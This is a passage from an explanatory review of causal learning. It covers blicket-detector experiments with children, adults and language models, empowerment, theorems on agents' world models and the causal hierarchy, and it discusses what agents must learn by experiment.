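Suppose A and C must both be present to turn on the machine. A proposer tests A and B while the matched explorer tests A and C, so the proposer learns that the machine lit up. Next, the proposer tests A and C while the explorer tests B alone, and the machine stays dark. A proposer who took these results at face value would wrongly conclude that A and B work together and that A and C do not.

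Proposers who knew that the results came from someone else, but could not see that person's tests, would have learned almost nothing from a series of lights and failures about which objects mattered. Samiei and colleagues do not say what the proposers believed about the source of the results. The proposers picked the right set of objects 12% of the time and the right rule 57% of the time, not much better than the roughly 6% and 50% expected from random guessing. Either confusion or useless feedback could explain these scores.

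This weakens the claim that the experiment isolates the value of seeing one's own results. A clearer test would ask people to propose a combination, then show them the combination the explorer tested and its result. If they did better than ordinary observers, planning a test would be useful even without seeing its result. If they did worse, planning one test might be interfering with learning from another.

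The same study tested six language models, all older systems by December 2026, and each model chose its own tests. OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025 and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini that August, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash the same year. The two DeepSeek names refer to whichever version the company offered at the time, so they do not identify exact models.

| Learner | Conjunctive machines fully solved | Disjunctive machines fully solved | Average tests when a conjunctive machine was solved |
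|---|---|---|---|
| Adult explorers | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 13.8 |
| deepseek-reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 7.5 |
| deepseek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 12.0 |

GPT-5 solved 92% of the conjunctive machines, while the adults solved 67%. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models fell short of the top humans, whom they defined as people with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten this group on accuracy. AI systems can now learn causal structure in blicket detector tasks, at least when the detectors are this small, whereas Goddu and Gopnik wrote in their 2024 review that such systems did not.

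Samiei and colleagues also write that language models do not consistently gain from choosing their own interventions. Their experiment can't show this, because no model received another learner's tests for comparison. The 24 trials consisted of six arrangements, each repeated four times with the models' randomness setting at zero, so they may provide less independent evidence than 24 different arrangements would.

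### Predicting an effect without producing it

A learner can know what will happen next without realising that it could make the same thing happen. Goddu and Gopnik describe an experiment in which toddlers saw an egg-shaped object light up after a toy car hit one block, but not after it hit another. The toddlers soon looked towards the egg only when the car hit the first block, whether a person had pushed the car or it had moved by itself.

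The experimenter then asked the children to make the egg light up. Two- and three-year-olds who had seen a person push the car pushed it into the right block themselves. Those who had seen it move by itself did not, although they had learned to predict the light just as well. Four-year-olds succeeded in both cases.

In a similar experiment, two- and three-year-olds also succeeded after seeing the car move by itself, provided that the experimenter described the car as making the effect happen. Nobody had shown these children what to do, which suggests that the younger children who saw a person push the car were not just copying the push. Goddu and Gopnik conclude that children younger than four tend to see people as making things happen, while treating other events as sequences that they can expect but not control.

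Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) discuss an account of learning that would lead us to expect such gaps. In this account, a learner might discover by watching that a barometer predicts the weather, and separately by trial and error that moving the needle does not change the weather. Keeping two sets of associations would work in many situations, but it fails to capture how observations and interventions are related. Someone with a causal graph can use what they have observed to predict the result of an action they have never tried.

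A rat could face a version of the barometer problem. Suppose a light comes before both a tone and food. A rat that hears the tone has reason to look for food, because the light was probably on. If the rat produces the tone by pressing a lever, it has no such reason. A rat that understood the difference would look for food less often after causing the tone than after merely hearing it. But it might also look less often because it was busy with the lever, so an experimenter would have to rule that out.

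Goddu and Gopnik accept that several experiments suggest rats can learn about causal structure by observation and then intervene effectively. They also mention apes that saw a trail of yogurt drips near a hiding place. The apes took the drips as a sign of hidden yogurt only if the trail had appeared after someone hid the yogurt, not if it had been there all along. But overall, they consider the evidence for humanlike causal understanding in other animals very limited.

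Tool use can make animals look more knowledgeable than they are. Experimenters have waved two sticks in front of chimpanzees to show that one was rigid and the other floppy. The chimpanzees did not reliably choose the rigid stick to pull in a distant reward, and often kept trying with the floppy one. According to Goddu and Gopnik, chimpanzees and New Caledonian crows both struggle to learn causal relations from anything except their own actions, even though the crows are skilled tool users. Even when an animal causes something by accident, it does not usually learn to do it on purpose.

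It is also hard to know what an animal has learned from watching another. If one animal sees another crack a nut with a stone, it may become interested in stones and then discover by trial and error what they can do. Goddu and Gopnik think some primates do imitate in the full sense, but much less than humans. Human babies copy new actions on objects by nine months. In one experiment, 14-month-olds saw an adult switch on a light box by touching it with their head. If the adult's hands were free, the babies used their heads too, but if a blanket kept the adult's hands out of the way, the babies used their own hands. They seem to have considered what the adult was trying to do, not just how the adult moved.

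On this account, adult humans stand out because their causal knowledge is impersonal and because they can apply it well beyond the situation in which they learned it. An animal's or a baby's knowledge may have neither quality, or some of one without the other. For example, babies only a few months old can learn to move a mobile with a ribbon tied to one foot, but they have to learn again if an experimenter ties the ribbon to the other foot. Most of the experiments with children come from Western, educated and relatively wealthy populations, so these abilities may appear at different ages elsewhere.

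Acting might even help people learn to watch. Three-month-old babies can't yet reach for things well, but Velcro mittens let them pick up toys. After wearing them, the babies paid attention to other people's reaching in much the same way as six-month-olds, who can reach for themselves. One interpretation is that infants understand other people's actions by relating them to their own. Other researchers believe babies are born with a concept of agents that pursue goals. Goddu and Gopnik propose experiments that would directly compare what infants learn from watching events with what they learn from causing them.

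## From single effects to a general model

The baby who has to relearn how to move the mobile when the ribbon is tied to the other foot knows one effect of one action. An adult who presses "play" on a new speaker and hears nothing will check the power cable. Lucas and colleagues use this example to illustrate an overhypothesis. The adult has learned from other appliances that they usually need both power and a switch in the right position, and this narrows down what could be wrong with the new one.

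### Learning what kind of rule to expect

The tests that show which objects matter can also show what kind of rule applies. Suppose a machine follows one rule for all objects, either disjunctive or conjunctive, but responds wrongly one time in ten, and each object has an even chance of being a blicket. A learner tries A alone, then B alone, and sees nothing either time, then tries both together and sees a light.

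If the rule is conjunctive and both objects are blickets, the machine worked properly all three times, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. Every other explanation requires at least one malfunction. To compare the two rules, the learner averages over the four possible sets of blickets (neither object, A, B or both). If r is a rule and s is a set of blickets, then

P(r | results) ∝ P(r) × Σ P(s) P(results | r, s)

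The sum is 0.243 for the conjunctive rule and 0.063 for the disjunctive one, so these results multiply the odds of a conjunctive rule by about 3.9.

The learner then sees two new objects, D and F. The machine stays dark with D alone and lights up with D and F together, and nobody tests F alone. These results are equally likely under either rule, but D has a 1 in 6 chance of being a blicket if the rule is disjunctive, since F could have lit the machine by itself, and a 5 in 6 chance if the rule is conjunctive.

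The table compares a sceptical learner, who initially gives a conjunctive rule a 10% probability, with an open-minded one, who initially gives it 50%. Each pair of training objects behaves as A and B did.

| Training pairs seen | Sceptical: rule is conjunctive | Sceptical: D is a blicket | Open-minded: rule is conjunctive | Open-minded: D is a blicket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 23% | 50% | 50% |
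| 1 | 30% | 37% | 79% | 70% |
| 2 | 62% | 58% | 94% | 79% |
| 3 | 86% | 74% | 98% | 82% |

Statisticians call this a hierarchical Bayesian model because the same evidence changes beliefs at two levels, about which objects are blickets and about what kind of rule the machine follows. Both learners reason correctly, but the sceptic needs more evidence to reach the same conclusion.

### Why children accept unusual rules

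Lucas and colleagues made a similar comparison with 32 four-year-olds and 138 undergraduates. After a demonstration of either a conjunctive or a disjunctive machine, everyone saw the same ambiguous tests of new objects, including a D and an F like those above. After the conjunctive demonstration, children called D a blicket 66% of the time and adults did 24% of the time. After the disjunctive demonstration, both groups usually said D was not a blicket.

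To check whether the adults were just stricter about the word "blicket", the researchers ran a second experiment in which they also asked 74 children and 82 adults which objects they would use to turn the machine on. After the conjunctive demonstration, 21 of 25 children chose more than one object, while 18 of 28 adults chose only one. The machine had lit up in half the tests that included D and half of those that included another object, E, yet 92% of the children called D a blicket and 68% said the same of E, so they weren't simply counting how often an object accompanied a light.

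Children do not seem to expect conjunctive rules from the start. Among those who saw no demonstration, 42% called D a blicket, not much more than the 32% who did so after the disjunctive demonstration. Lucas and colleagues suggest that children may share adults' preference for disjunctive rules but give it up more easily.

*Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* cites a 2017 paper by Gopnik, O'Grady and others, on flexibility from childhood through adolescence to adulthood, as further evidence that children learn conjunctive rules more readily than adults. According to Samiei and colleagues, researchers have also observed adults' difficulty with these rules across cultures and socioeconomic contexts. But adults do much better when they can run their own tests, so their difficulty probably comes partly from a shortage of evidence.

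*When Younger Learners Can Be Better* (Gopnik, Griffiths and Lucas, 2015) considers two explanations. Children have seen less of the world, so they may have weaker expectations, like the open-minded learner in the table. Or they may search more widely, trying ideas that an adult would never consider. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) argues that a long, protected childhood gives humans time for this kind of search before they have to concentrate on getting things done. A single judgement about D cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both predict that children will call it a blicket more often than adults do. The result also doesn't mean that children learn better in general. If most causes in daily life work independently, an adult's expectations will usually lead to the right answer sooner.

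### Exploring with and without a list of possible rules

In these experiments an adult chose the evidence, but Kosoy, Liu and colleagues let 85 children aged four and five experiment for themselves on a virtual machine with three objects. Each child first watched a video of two other machines. For about half the children, the video made clear that one machine was disjunctive and the other conjunctive, while the rest saw ambiguous evidence. The experimenter then said that the new machine could work like either of the two, and asked the child to find out how it worked.

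Children usually turned the machine on within half a minute, then kept experimenting for another two or three minutes. Of those who had seen both kinds of rule, 71% ran enough tests for an ideal reasoner to identify the blickets, compared with 32% of the others. They tried 5.4 different combinations on average, while the others tried 3.8. Knowing which kinds of rule were possible seems to have helped them choose useful tests.

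Kosoy and colleagues compared the children with two idealised learning algorithms, which considered 11 explanations (seven disjunctive and four conjunctive). One always chose the test with the highest expected information gain, while the other planned ahead to finish in as few tests as possible. Both averaged between 3.5 and 4 tests. The children ran between 9 and 15 tests, depending on the group, and often repeated themselves. About two-thirds tried the same objects in a different order, and nearly a fifth tested the machine with nothing on it.

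Many of these tests would be wasted if the 11 explanations were the only possibilities, but they make sense if the order of the objects might matter or the machine might be unreliable. Kosoy and colleagues think the children were considering such possibilities, although children who were distracted or enjoying themselves might also repeat tests. The comparison still shows that a test's expected information gain depends on which explanations the learner is considering. A good overhypothesis reduces the number of explanations to consider, but it can also exclude the correct one.

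Reward alone might not teach an agent to explore like this. Kosoy and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for turning on the light would learn to put every object on the machine and find out nothing about the rule.

People also seem to deliberately choose interventions that are informative about abstract causal structure (the kind of rule at work), even when other interventions would help more with the immediate task. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* cites Jiang and Lucas (2024) as evidence for this. Suppose a learner knows that A and B are blickets and needs to find out whether C is one. Testing A alone won't help with C, but it will show whether one blicket is enough to turn on the machine, which will help with every object the learner meets later.

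### The disjunctive bias in language models

Language models did poorly at this at first. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), researchers described a striped machine and a dotted one to GPT-3 and PaLM, then asked which of the two a new checkerboard machine resembled. Neither model could work out the causal structure from the descriptions.

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) let newer models experiment by turning the blicket detector into a text game, where a model types commands to move objects on and off the machine. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, reliably identified disjunctive rules but struggled with conjunctive ones. This disjunctive bias appeared across model families, sizes and prompting methods, and performance fell as the games became more complex. When given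 a written version of the experiment by Lucas and colleagues, the models answered more like adults than like children.

GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have picked up the bias from text written by adults. But models do not share all human biases in causal reasoning. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compares more than 20 models with people on problems in which two causes share an effect. People tend to lower their estimate of one cause's probability too little after learning that the other was present, and they tend to treat independent causes as related. Most of the models did not show these biases. Similar answers on blicket problems are therefore weak evidence that the models reason as adults do.

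To reduce the disjunctive bias, GX-Chen and colleagues had a model propose many explanations before it started testing. Their software removed duplicates, gave the rest equal weight, and prompted the model to choose actions that would rule out as many of them as possible. After each new set of results, it updated the list and repeated the process. In games with eight objects, models that started with more distinct explanations explored better, answered more accurately, and no longer did worse on conjunctive rules.

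GX-Chen and colleagues describe this as flattening the model's prior, which would make it more like the open-minded learner in the table. The procedure also gives the model a written list, so better record-keeping may account for some of the improvement. The procedure can only help with explanations the model generates. Eight objects and two rules allow 512 combinations of blickets and rule, or 9 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely, whereas a list of 16 represents only 4 bits.

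Some newer models have largely closed the gap in simple versions of the task, but others have not. In Samiei and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 did almost as well on conjunctive machines as on disjunctive ones, while the other five models did much worse on conjunctive machines. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard machine of both kinds. However, GX-Chen and colleagues' instructions mentioned only a hidden rule, whereas the instructions in this study described both rules in advance. Kosoy and colleagues found that a similar hint made a large difference to children's exploration. Claude's perfect score therefore shows that it could choose between two given rules, but doesn't show whether it would have thought of the conjunctive rule unprompted.

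### When the rule changes without warning

*Separable Pathways* then tested Claude with a rule that was not in its instructions. Of five objects, the machine at first needed A and B together, but after a set number of successes it silently switched to needing C, D and E. To answer correctly, an agent had to notice that its old explanation had stopped working and look for a new one.

The researchers compared three versions of the agent. The basic version had only the task description. The second also had a "context graph", a map that guided it through testing single objects and combinations, evaluating its hypotheses and verifying its answer. The third added monitors, which used a smaller model to check for signs that the standard rules no longer fitted. If a monitor detected a change, the software notified the agent that the rule appeared to have changed and added a stage for investigating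 it.

| Agent | Answered before the change | Answered right after triggering the change | Kept testing after the change | Correct among those that kept testing | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 13 | 7 | 30 | 22 | 35 of 50 |
| Context graph | 3 | 14 | 33 | 31 | 34 of 50 |
| Context graph and monitors | 4 | 3 | 43 | 41 | 45 of 50 |

Agents that answered before the change were always right because the old rule still applied. Those that answered immediately after triggering the change were always wrong because they had seen no evidence of the new rule. Among the agents that kept testing, the context graph raised accuracy from 73% to 94%. The monitors hardly changed that figure, but they reduced the share of agents that stopped immediately after triggering the change from 28% to 6%. Alderete and colleagues conclude that the graph improved reasoning, while the monitors made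 sure that the agent gathered evidence of the new rule before answering.

This is good evidence that the software around a model, or harness, can affect different parts of causal learning separately. It is weaker evidence that agents need such help to revise their ideas about what kind of rule to expect. The basic agent found the new rule in 22 of the 30 games in which it kept testing, and in 79 of 81 in an easier version where C alone turned on the machine after the change. In all eight of its failures in the harder version, it named all five objects, so it had apparently noticed the change but failed to narrow down the cause.

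The monitors also did some of the hardest work for the agent, because Alderete and colleagues had written the possibility of a rule change into the software. They acknowledge that the agent was selecting from overhypotheses prepared in advance, not inventing new ones. The accuracy figures are also weak because they compare only the games in which each agent kept testing, and these may have differed in difficulty. The researchers adopted this measure after seeing earlier results and refined the task and the harness over many rounds with models from one company.

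The extra structure did not help with every kind of surprise. When the right objects turned on the machine only 70% of the time, each of the three agents was correct in 73–77% of games. A monitor detected the unreliability in 77% of games, but the agent still struggled to tell a blicket that had failed from an object that never worked. When the order of the objects mattered, the full system solved 30% of games and the basic agent 20%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

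### Control as a guide to causes

An agent that chooses tests by expected information gain needs a list of possible explanations. *Empowerment* is a measure that does not require one. It tells an agent how much influence its actions can have on what happens next, whether or not the results are useful. If A is the agent's action and O is the outcome, the mutual information between them is

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

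The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before knowing which action the agent took, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Empowerment is the highest value the agent can achieve by varying how often it takes each action:

Empowerment = max over P(a) of I(A; O)

A light switch with two settings gives its user 1 bit of empowerment, while a dimmer with eight reliable settings gives 3 bits. A dimmer that set the brightness at random when turned would give none.

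Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that seeking empowerment could help an agent avoid the "noisy TV" problem, where a program that seeks novelty gets stuck watching random static. The static is always new, but the agent can't control it. An agent that seeks expected information gain can also avoid this trap if it measures what it learns about causes. Once every remaining explanation predicts the same static, watching more of it provides no information about causes.

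To find out what people prefer, Yiu and colleagues showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three star-making machines, each with three slots. The first made stars of the same size whichever slot was used. The second made large, medium or small stars depending on the slot, and the third made stars of random sizes. If the only choice is which slot to use, the second machine gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of empowerment and the other two give none.

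Participants then had to make things they had not seen before. When asked for an extra-small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose a new, smaller slot on the second machine. Most could also apply what they had learned to hats of different sizes. When asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the second.

When the machine was for play instead, only 31% of children and 59% of adults picked the second machine, and the children's choices were spread almost evenly across all three. This fits poorly with the idea that children explore mainly to gain control. Adults choosing a machine for work also preferred the one that always made the same star to the random one, although neither gave them any control over size. They may have valued a reliable result.

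In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines. On one, the slot determined a star's size while its brightness varied at random, and on the other, the slot determined brightness while size varied at random. When asked to make an extra-large star, 45.5% of children and 63% of adults chose the right slot out of eight. Most participants also knew which machine to keep for making bigger or brighter things. They had therefore learned to ignore a conspicuous feature they could not control. But they were given a goal, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they would seek control for its own sake.

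Babies provide better evidence of that. Yiu and colleagues describe studies in which babies learned to turn their heads or kick to produce an effect, and kept doing so while barely glancing at the result. Babies also smiled and cooed when their actions reliably caused something, but not when the same thing happened regardless of what they did. In a more recent study, babies alternated between kicking to move a mobile and lying still. The mobile moved less as a result, but the babies got a clearer idea of whether they were causing the movement.

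Yiu and colleagues go further, claiming that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment and that increasing empowerment leads to a more accurate model. The first claim is too strong. Someone who discovers that the third star machine is random understands it better but can't control it any better. The usual definition of empowerment also depends on what an agent's actions could do, whether or not the agent knows it. They acknowledge that researchers usually treat empowerment as a property of the agent's situation, and that nobody has yet formally connected it to the theory of causal graphs.

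More control does not always bring a better model. A person can reach farther with a longer stick without learning anything new about sticks, and a dog that barks to be let out has some control over the door without understanding how doors work. An agent can also mistake a coincidence for control, as in the earlier example of restarting a server only when traffic has already begun to drop.

A more modest version of the claim is plausible, namely that trying different actions and watching for reliable differences is a good way to find causes one can use. The star-machine studies do not directly test even this version. In the first study, everyone watched the same demonstrations. In the second, participants had to put 18 stars into six slots, with no more than three in each, so everyone used each slot equally often. A desire for control therefore could not have changed how much evidence anyone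 gathered about each slot. A better test would let people explore whichever machine they liked, then check whether those who sought control were better at predicting what the machines would do.

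## Whether a capable agent must have a causal model, and must experiment to get one

A dog that barks to be let out doesn't need to understand doors, because it has one goal and one door. An agent that had to get through any door, whatever someone had done to the lock or the hinges, would probably need to know how doors work. Researchers at Google DeepMind have formalized this intuition in two theorems, proving that a sufficiently capable agent must have something like a model of its environment.

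The theorems do not establish how the agent got its causal model. It might have experimented, read a manual, or copied someone who already understood the system. Whether an agent needs a causal model and whether it needs to have experimented are separate questions with different evidence, although people often treat them as one.

### Agents that cope with many changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a score (its utility) that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Its regret is the gap between its average utility and that of the best possible agent. Someone then intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing a variable's value or swapping "on" for "off", and tells the agent what has changed. The agent has to choose well without practice in the changed environment.

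The theorem covers agents whose regret is at most δ after every such intervention, including random mixtures of them. From the decisions of such an agent, a researcher who knows how utility is calculated can work out an approximate causal graph of everything that influences utility. For each variable V in the graph, the error in the recovered probabilities has a limit:

|P′(V | causes of V) − P(V | causes of V)| ≤ γ(δ)

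P is the true probability and P′ the recovered one. The limit γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero, and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. We can therefore recover the exact graph from a perfect agent's decisions, but only an approximation that may lack some weak causal links from those of a slightly imperfect agent. Richens and Everitt also prove the reverse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to keep its regret low.

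The proof relies on finding where the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent earns a point for guessing correctly whether a lamp is on, and a researcher wants to know the probability, p, that the lamp lights when someone turns on a switch. The researcher tells the agent that someone turned on the switch with probability q and otherwise unplugged the lamp. The chance that the lamp is on is then q × p, so a perfect agent will guess "off" if this is below 1/2 and "on" if it is above. If the guess changes at q = 0.625, p must be 0.8.

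The researcher can do the same with the switch turned off. If p is different, the switch must affect the lamp. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might change its guess slightly too early or too late, so a change at q = 0.625 would show only that p was between 0.76 and 0.84. The full proof works backwards from the variables that directly affect utility to their causes, then to the causes of those causes.

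Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases but has side effects. To assess these patients well from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

But no real doctor or AI agent copes with every possible change, and one that copes with fewer would presumably encode only part of the graph. The theorem also doesn't apply when one decision is best in every environment, since the agent then has nothing to adapt to. And it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the parts of the environment that determine its utility, which excludes most of what autonomous agents do. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to some sequences of decisions that do alter the environment.

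### Agents that pursue long goals

The second theorem is about agents that act repeatedly on one environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and rules that never change, that the agent always sees which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

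For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Here δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.07 at depth 101. Even with a failure rate of 50%, the error at depth 101 is at most 0.1. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have an accurate model even if it often fails.

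Rare events are an exception. If an action has a 1% chance of some result, the same formula allows an error of about 1.5 percentage points at depth 101 with a failure rate of 10%, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet this standard of competence even if nothing in its choices indicated that the result was possible.

A stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes illustrates how the proof works. A researcher asks an agent to choose between two goals, opening the door at most r times in ten pushes or opening it more than r times. When r is 6, "more than six" is the better bet, with a 65% chance of success. When r is 7, "at most seven" is better, with a 62% chance. A perfect agent would therefore switch goals between r = 6 and r = 7, and the researcher could infer from the switch that the door opens on roughly 65% to 74% of pushes. With 100 pushes, the range would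 be only about one percentage point wide.

An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need this knowledge. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely each one is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that observing such an agent's choices, even if it chooses perfectly, does not usefully narrow down the probabilities. The theorem is therefore compatible with the dog's success at the door.

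They also tested agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model from the agents' choices, and its average error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, though the environment was tiny compared with a computer network or a laboratory.

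Later work has relaxed some of the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, although the model recovered from a partly random agent is less accurate. It also shows that the proof works with simpler goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) suggests that an agent may need an accurate model only of the steps that decide whether it succeeds.

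### What kind of model, and where it came from

The term "world model" can suggest more than these theorems prove. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for everything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean only that an agent's choices contain enough information to predict what its actions will do. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would qualify. They acknowledge that the theorem does not show that an agent uses this information to plan. It also does not show that the agent could revise the model after a surprise.

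An agent can achieve many goals without a full causal graph. Suppose that pressing a button always changes a temperature gauge and a warning light at once. An agent can learn to predict both changes, and plan around them, without knowing whether the gauge controls the light or the light controls the gauge. It would need to know which controls which only if someone disconnected one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The difference resembles Goddu and Gopnik's distinction between first-personal and impersonal knowledge. An agent can know what its own button press does without knowing what would happen if something else moved the gauge.

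Neither theorem depends on how the agent acquired its model. In the lamp example, the agent could have learned about the switch by flipping it or by reading a wiring diagram. The simulated agents of Richens and colleagues learned from records of random actions, so their data came from interventions, but nobody had chosen those interventions to answer a question.

Both theorems also assume that the agent knows which environment or goal it faces. An agent that encounters undocumented software does not know this. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* removes the assumption, so the agent has only its own history to rely on, and any model it has of the situation must be in its memory. This is closer to learning by experiment, because what the agent remembers depends partly on what it has tried.

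Richens and Everitt add that an agent trained to do well in many environments has an incentive to learn a causal model, but can't learn one if its data are compatible with several. Whether the agent needs to experiment therefore depends on whether its data rule out all but one model.

### What data can settle

The proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that observations do not fully determine the effects of interventions is half of their causal hierarchy theorem. The hierarchy's three layers are seeing, doing, and imagining. Imagining covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. The theorem states that, for almost every causal system, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions about the next unanswered. "Almost every" means that if someone picked a system at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of picking an exception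 would be zero.

The second half of the theorem means that experiments have limits too. In system A from the treatment example, a patient recovers if the hidden factor U₂ is 1, whether or not they receive the treatment. In another system, C, treated patients recover if U₂ is 1 and untreated patients recover if U₂ is 0. The recovery rate in both systems is one half with or without the treatment, so even a randomised trial could not tell them apart, as Bareinboim and colleagues observe. However, a treated patient who failed to recover would have recovered without the treatment in system C but not in system A.

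A larger neural network does not avoid these limits. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) explains that many networks can fit the same observations equally well but disagree about the effect of an intervention. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies how far one must depart from the observed data before such models make different predictions; in some cases, a small departure might be enough.

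Pearl used the hierarchy to criticise machine learning in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). A shop can't learn from its sales records alone what would happen if it doubled a price, because customers would react to the new price. By the same reasoning, a language model trained only to predict text might seem unable to learn anything about causes.

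Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that learning passively is different from learning from observational data. Text contains clinical trials, laboratory reports and accounts of programmers changing a line of code to see whether a bug disappears. These are records of interventions, so a model that only reads them is still learning from interventional data. If a company doubled its prices in randomly chosen shops and published the results, a model could learn the effect by reading the report.

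Reading about other people's experiments only partly removes the need to experiment, because a report settles questions about the system its authors tested, and perhaps about similar ones. Text also contains many causal claims that rest on correlations or are wrong. According to *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), a language model picks up the patterns in how scientists write about causes, and these match real causes because the writers understood them. Those patterns could help a model propose sensible experiments in a well-studied field, but would help less with a system unlike any that people have written about.

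### Learning how to experiment

Knowing the results of many experiments is different from knowing how to run one. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could learn to experiment from rewards alone. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many different problems so that it learns how to solve new ones.

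Each problem was a new causal system with five variables, one of them hidden. The network had four turns in which it could set a visible variable to 5 and observe the others. The environment then set one variable to −5, and the network had to pick the variable that would now have the highest value, receiving that variable's value as its reward. Nobody programmed rules of causal reasoning into the network. After training, the researchers froze its connections and tested it on 408 systems it had never seen, so it could learn about each one only by holding information in memory during the problem.

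The trained network scored higher than one that intervened at random. It also outperformed a network that could look up cases where a variable happened to equal 5 but could not set the variable. This advantage was clear only when there was a hidden common cause, where theory predicts interventions matter most. Dasgupta and colleagues described the work as the first direct demonstration that causal reasoning could arise from this kind of training.

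But random choice was fairly easy to beat. With four visible variables and four turns, the best plan was generally to try each variable once, and a random chooser would do that only about 9% of the time. The comparison shows that the network learned to avoid wasting tests. It is weaker evidence that the network chose each test based on the previous result, as a good player of the blicket detector does.

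Even the network that could only look up cases outperformed the best possible strategy based on correlations. This doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem. In every system, causes ran only from earlier variables to later ones in a fixed order, and the network may have learned this during training. If so, it already knew part of the causal graph and needed fewer experiments.

Dasgupta and colleagues let their network practise intervening during training, whereas Lampinen and colleagues trained theirs only to imitate records of an expert. The expert first set each of five variables in turn, then used the results to make one of them as large as possible. In the training records, variable D never influenced variable E, directly or indirectly. In the test, D was an important cause of E, and the network had to discover this by running its own experiments.

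The network earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched those of simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far. In a second experiment with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network correctly tested those five even in combinations absent from its training. Follow-up tests confirmed that it still had to intervene in each new system rather than only watch.

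Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In a word game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties, which the model wasn't told, determined which object earned a reward. The model could change an object's features to find out which property mattered. The four worked examples in its prompt covered only two of the three properties. The model could apply the method to the third only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

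These results show that a network can learn a method of experimenting without having experimented, but not that it can learn to design good experiments, because the expert always tried every relevant variable and the cue identified the relevant ones. The systems were also small, had no feedback loops and offered few possible actions. Lampinen and colleagues expect that models with some active training will generally be more reliable than purely passive ones.

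Imitation does not always work, either. In 2022, Kosoy and colleagues trained a network to imitate others on a virtual blicket detector, and it performed poorly. A different kind of network did somewhat better, but only when the researchers forced it to explore. Lampinen and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis in which Ortega and others warn that a learner can't in general learn to imitate an expert well from demonstrations alone if the expert knows something the demonstrations leave out. For example, an expert who already knows which button works will press it immediately, and a network that copies this will press a button without first testing which one works.

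Language models have since identified hidden rules on blicket detectors by running their own tests, as GPT-5 did in a study by Samiei and colleagues. This fits the idea that models can learn to experiment before they encounter a particular system. But developers now usually follow text prediction with reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards, so it is unclear from the newer results how much of the skill came from reading.

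### Whether the human case is a good guide

Humans are the best evidence that a capable agent benefits from causal models, but their abilities may depend a lot on the world they live in. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) argues that human causal thinking is adapted to particular circumstances. Most everyday events have one or a few obvious causes, as when a cat knocks a vase off a shelf. Similar objects behave similarly, so someone who understands cups already knows a lot about bowls. Other people designed much of the environment and can explain how it works. People can also often intervene easily, so they avoid the much harder problem of working out causes from observation.

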